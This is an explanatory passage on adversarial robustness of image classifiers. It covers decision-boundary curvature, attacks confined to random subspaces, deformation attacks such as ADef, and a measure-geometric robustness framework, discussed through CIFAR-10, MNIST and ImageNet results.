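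On ResNet-18, the cosine between DeepFool's perturbations and the gradient was 0.14, which is evidence against a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation at that angle would be about seven times as long as the shortest one. But DeepFool's median perturbation on CIFAR-10 was only 1.5 times as long as SuperDeepFool's. Although the two figures may come from different networks, the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that the boundary changes direction considerably between the point DeepFool finds and the nearest boundary point.

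The directions that Paiton and colleagues found also suggest that the boundary bends. A linear classifier with ten labels has nine score gaps for each image, each with a fixed gradient. An exact search for the nearest point would find no useful directions after the ninth, because a tenth direction perpendicular to the others would leave every gap unchanged. Their search is approximate, so it might find a few more. But it found fifty, at slowly growing distances, which is easier to explain if the boundary bends towards the image.

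### Measuring the curvature directly

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. The effect of curvature on an attack depends on how R compares with the distance to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 away. If R is 10, the boundary departs from a flat one by 0.0005 at a point 0.1 to the side. If R is 0.2, it departs by 0.027, more than a quarter of the distance to the boundary.

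A boundary in a space with n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along it. For CIFAR-10 images, n is 3,072, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures. They come from the second derivatives of the score gap, divided by the length of its gradient.

Fawzi and colleagues computed the curvatures of the decision boundaries of two networks, LeNet and NIN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and only a few directions were strongly curved. They show this in a graph but do not give the number of curved directions.

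The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also unusually curved along them near 1,000 other images. Noise within the 200 strongest shared directions changed many more labels than noise perpendicular to them. The researchers also measured what share of the ℓ2 length of various changes lay within these 200 directions.

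| Change | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Spatial gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The share for noise is about what we would expect by chance, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. For a DeepFool perturbation on LeNet, a share of 0.64 means that 41% of its squared length lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. So the boundary is flat in most directions, but adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the few directions where it is curved.

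Fawzi and colleagues also found more negative than positive curvature near ordinary images. By their formula, negative curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image on both sides of the nearest point. The sign reverses when the curvature is measured from an image that has just crossed the boundary, and they used this to detect adversarial examples. On LeNet, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones. The table with these percentages gives the opposite signs from the text, so the direction of the bend is less certain than the reversal.

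Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026, at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks with a smoother function in place of the commonly used max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and therefore no second derivative there.

- Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images.
- The boundary was more curved within the directions that the attack had found than within random ones, which agrees with the earlier study.
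- Ordinary networks again tended towards negative curvature. Paiton and colleagues describe this as the boundary bowing outward, which could mean that it closes around the image, but their remark about which radii are possible fits the opposite reading.
- The training method affected curvature and distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

They also dispute the formulas in earlier work. On a sphere of radius r, every principal curvature should be 1/r. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had an average error of 0.1. But the formula returns ten values instead of nine, and one extra zero would produce exactly this error. The same explanation fits the errors on all nine spheres in the test, so the formula appears to get the real curvatures right.

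A second formula, which doesn't scale the gradient to length 1, had much larger errors. The formula printed by Fawzi and colleagues in 2017 has the same form, so their curvature values are correct only if they scaled the gradient in their calculations, which the paper doesn't state. The concentration of DeepFool perturbations in the 200 directions and the greater effect of noise there were measured directly, so both findings hold even if the curvature values are inexact.

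Deep networks do not always have flat decision boundaries. *Exponential expressivity* shows mathematically that a boundary can become exponentially more curved as layers are added, though that analysis assumes random weights and the measurements above are from trained networks. Flatness near an image also does not extend far from it. When Engstrom and colleagues rotated photographs, the predicted label switched back and forth several times.

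The boundary's curvature also helps explain universal perturbations, each of which changes the labels of many different images. According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), the perpendiculars to the boundary near different images lie roughly in a shared subspace, which partly explains why one perturbation works on many images. But a flat model of the boundary gives a limit on the perturbation's size that is too loose to explain how vulnerable deep networks are, and curvature accounts for the remaining vulnerability.

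### Searching only random directions

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the smallest label-changing perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional image space. If the decision boundary is flat enough, this perturbation is about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one.

For a flat boundary, this is because only the part of the gradient within the subspace helps to close the score gap. Each of n perpendicular random directions contains, on average, 1/n of the gradient's squared length, so a subspace spanned by m of them contains m/n of it. That part of the gradient is therefore √(m/n) times as long as the whole, and the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of √(n/m).

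A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the nearest boundary point was typically 0.09 away.

| Random directions allowed | Distance multiplied by | ℓ2 size | Typical change per value, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 123 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 | 388 | 35 | 23 |

An attacker who can use only 1% of the directions needs a perturbation ten times as long, but this would still change a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level. An attacker limited to one random direction needs a plainly visible change. This explains why the random noise in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment did so much less damage than a well-chosen change.

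For m = n/100, the proof of the rule requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. It then guarantees, with high probability, that the distance within the subspace is between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the predicted one. Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for every image. With 1% of the dimensions, the measured distances averaged 4% to 10% more than predicted.

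That agreement is good evidence that the boundary is flat in random directions. The boundary could still curve strongly in a few special directions, because any particular direction has only a small component in a random subspace.

The rule can also work when the directions aren't strictly random. For example, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only perturbations that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. These gave one direction for every 228 dimensions, so the rule predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimum. The combination they found was invisible in the photograph but made a network label it "pineapple".

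### Deformation directions are not random

A small deformation can change pixel values a lot along edges but not at all in uniform areas, so the pixel changes it can produce depend on the image. Training images also show many objects in slightly different positions and shapes, so classifiers may have learned to ignore some of these changes.

The relevant measure is the share of the classifier's gradient length that lies in the deformation directions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation that changes the label using only these directions is 1/share times as long as the smallest one using any direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient was (6, −8), with length 10, and a horizontal shift changed only the first pixel. The share is therefore 6/10, so an attack limited to horizontal shifts needs a perturbation 1.67 times as long.

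A share below √(m/n) would mean that the classifier has learned to be less sensitive to deformations than to random changes with the same number of dimensions, and a higher share would mean that it has learned to be more sensitive. The share depends on which deformations are allowed. Free fields can produce almost any small change wherever a greyscale image isn't flat, so their share is bound to be high, while shifts of the whole image provide only two directions.

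The image-gradient row in the table of shares approximates this measurement for shifts, since a small shift changes the image in proportion to its spatial gradient. The shares of 0.22 and 0.24 are just below the 0.25 expected by chance. Fawzi and colleagues connect this with the need to tolerate small geometric deformations, but values so close to chance show only that shifts don't particularly favour the sensitive directions. The share for the difference between two images, about 0.10, is much further below chance. The row also can't explain ADef's success, because ADef can apply a different displacement at every pixel.

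### Typical deformations and the worst one

Attacks search for the worst deformation, but cameras and moving objects mostly produce deformations that are not chosen to cause errors. Kanbak and colleagues measured robustness to typical deformations as the smallest geodesic distance at which at least half of random transformations cause an error. Their ranking of ImageNet networks changed when they switched to this measure.

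Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied random smooth deformations. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone, so it has no folds. They compared the effect of such deformations with that of random noise of the same ℓ2 size:

R = (average squared change in the output under deformation) / (average squared change in the output under noise)

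Before training, R was about 1, so the networks reacted equally to deformations and noise. Training lowered R by several orders of magnitude in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2√R, or 6% for R = 0.1 and 2% for R = 0.01. Stability to deformations alone did not correlate strongly with test error. A network can be stable to deformations because it reacts weakly to everything, and dividing by the effect of noise corrects for this. The correlation between R and test error doesn't prove that lowering R would make a network more accurate.

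R is closely related to the gradient's share. If all the deformation directions are equally likely, then to first order

R = (n/m) · share²

so R = 0.01 means that the share is a tenth of what chance would give. The random deformations in the experiment favour broad movements over fine ones, so this is only an approximation.

A network with a low R can still be easy to attack. Suppose one control point every 8 pixels determines a deformation of the same 224-pixel photograph, for a total of 1,568 numbers. If the directions were random, the distance of 0.09 would grow by a factor of √(150,528/1,568) = 9.8, to 0.88. If R is 0.01, it grows by another factor of ten, to 8.8. That is very large for an additive perturbation, but a deformation may need only small movements at strong edges to produce it, since shifting one sharp edge by a pixel in the earlier 224-pixel example produced an ℓ2 change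 of 15. The linear estimate is unreliable over such a distance, but it shows how a classifier could tolerate typical deformations very well and still fail on one of less than a pixel.

### When the new label is right

ADef's arrows are longest at edges, where the image's gradient is large. They would be concentrated there even if the classifier were equally sensitive everywhere, so this pattern isn't evidence that the classifier recognises objects by their outlines.

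The distances to different labels are more informative. Alaifari and colleagues deformed one handwritten 9 towards each of the other nine digits on MNIST-A.

| Chosen label | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum displacement (pixels) | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.53 |

The nearest labels are 4 and 7, which many people write much like a 9. We would expect this if the boundary partly follows the shapes of digits. But an 8 also resembles a 9, and reaching that label took a larger deformation, of 2.22 pixels. One digit also can't establish a pattern.

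Additive perturbations can also introduce features of the new label. In examples from Paiton and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified ships as cars only after the attack had added wheel-like shapes to them. One such ship, with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a larger perturbation of 1.20 was still clearly a horse. No single ℓ2 limit therefore separates changes that alter the meaning of a picture from those that don't.

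In apparent contrast, adversarial training also made the labels closest to each image more varied for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on ResNet-50, though for only six on a larger network. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that, after adversarial training, closeness to a label is a weaker sign of similarity in meaning. The wheels suggest that crossing to another label may still require more meaningful changes.

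Whether a changed label is an error depends on where people would change their answer. If they would start to read a 9 as a 4 at a displacement of 1 pixel, a classifier that switches at 0.57 pixels is wrong for displacements between 0.57 and 1, and one that switches at 1.5 is wrong for those between 1 and 1.5. Even a classifier that agreed with people would have a boundary near any 9 that looks like a 4, so a short distance to the boundary is a fault only if people would still give the original label once the classifier's label changes.

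ADef's successes on photographs are almost certainly classifier errors, except where two of the 1,000 labels would both be acceptable. The share of its successes on MNIST that are real errors is unknown, and measuring it would require people to label the deformed digits without having seen the originals.

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a mathematical framework in which to state such questions. Huang represents the plausible images as a smooth surface M within the space of all images, with a probability measure μ that describes how common they are. Each image x on M has an escape energy φ(x), the smallest cost of reaching the decision boundary along a permitted path. The escape set for a limit δ contains the images that can reach the boundary within that cost:

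X_δ = {x in M : φ(x) ≤ δ}

If the classifier labels every image on M correctly, μ(X_δ) is the share of images that a perfect attack with budget δ could move to the decision boundary, and the robust accuracy is 1 − μ(X_δ).

The paths start on M but may leave it, so an additive perturbation can pass through images that no camera would produce. The user decides which paths to permit. Permitting only deformations gives the problem that ADef tries to solve. However, the theory requires every image on M to have a permitted path to the boundary, and a uniformly grey image has none if only deformations are permitted.

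One could also permit only paths that stay on M. A 9 could then turn into a 4 only through a series of plausible digits, and every classifier that tells the two apart must change its output somewhere along the path. The escape energy measures how soon this happens, but it can't show whether that is too soon, because the theory contains no information about where people would draw the boundary.

Huang also distinguishes whether an adversarial example exists from whether a particular method can find it. It is still unclear whether ADef's low success rate against the PGD-trained MNIST-A reflects real robustness or a failure to find adversarial examples that exist.
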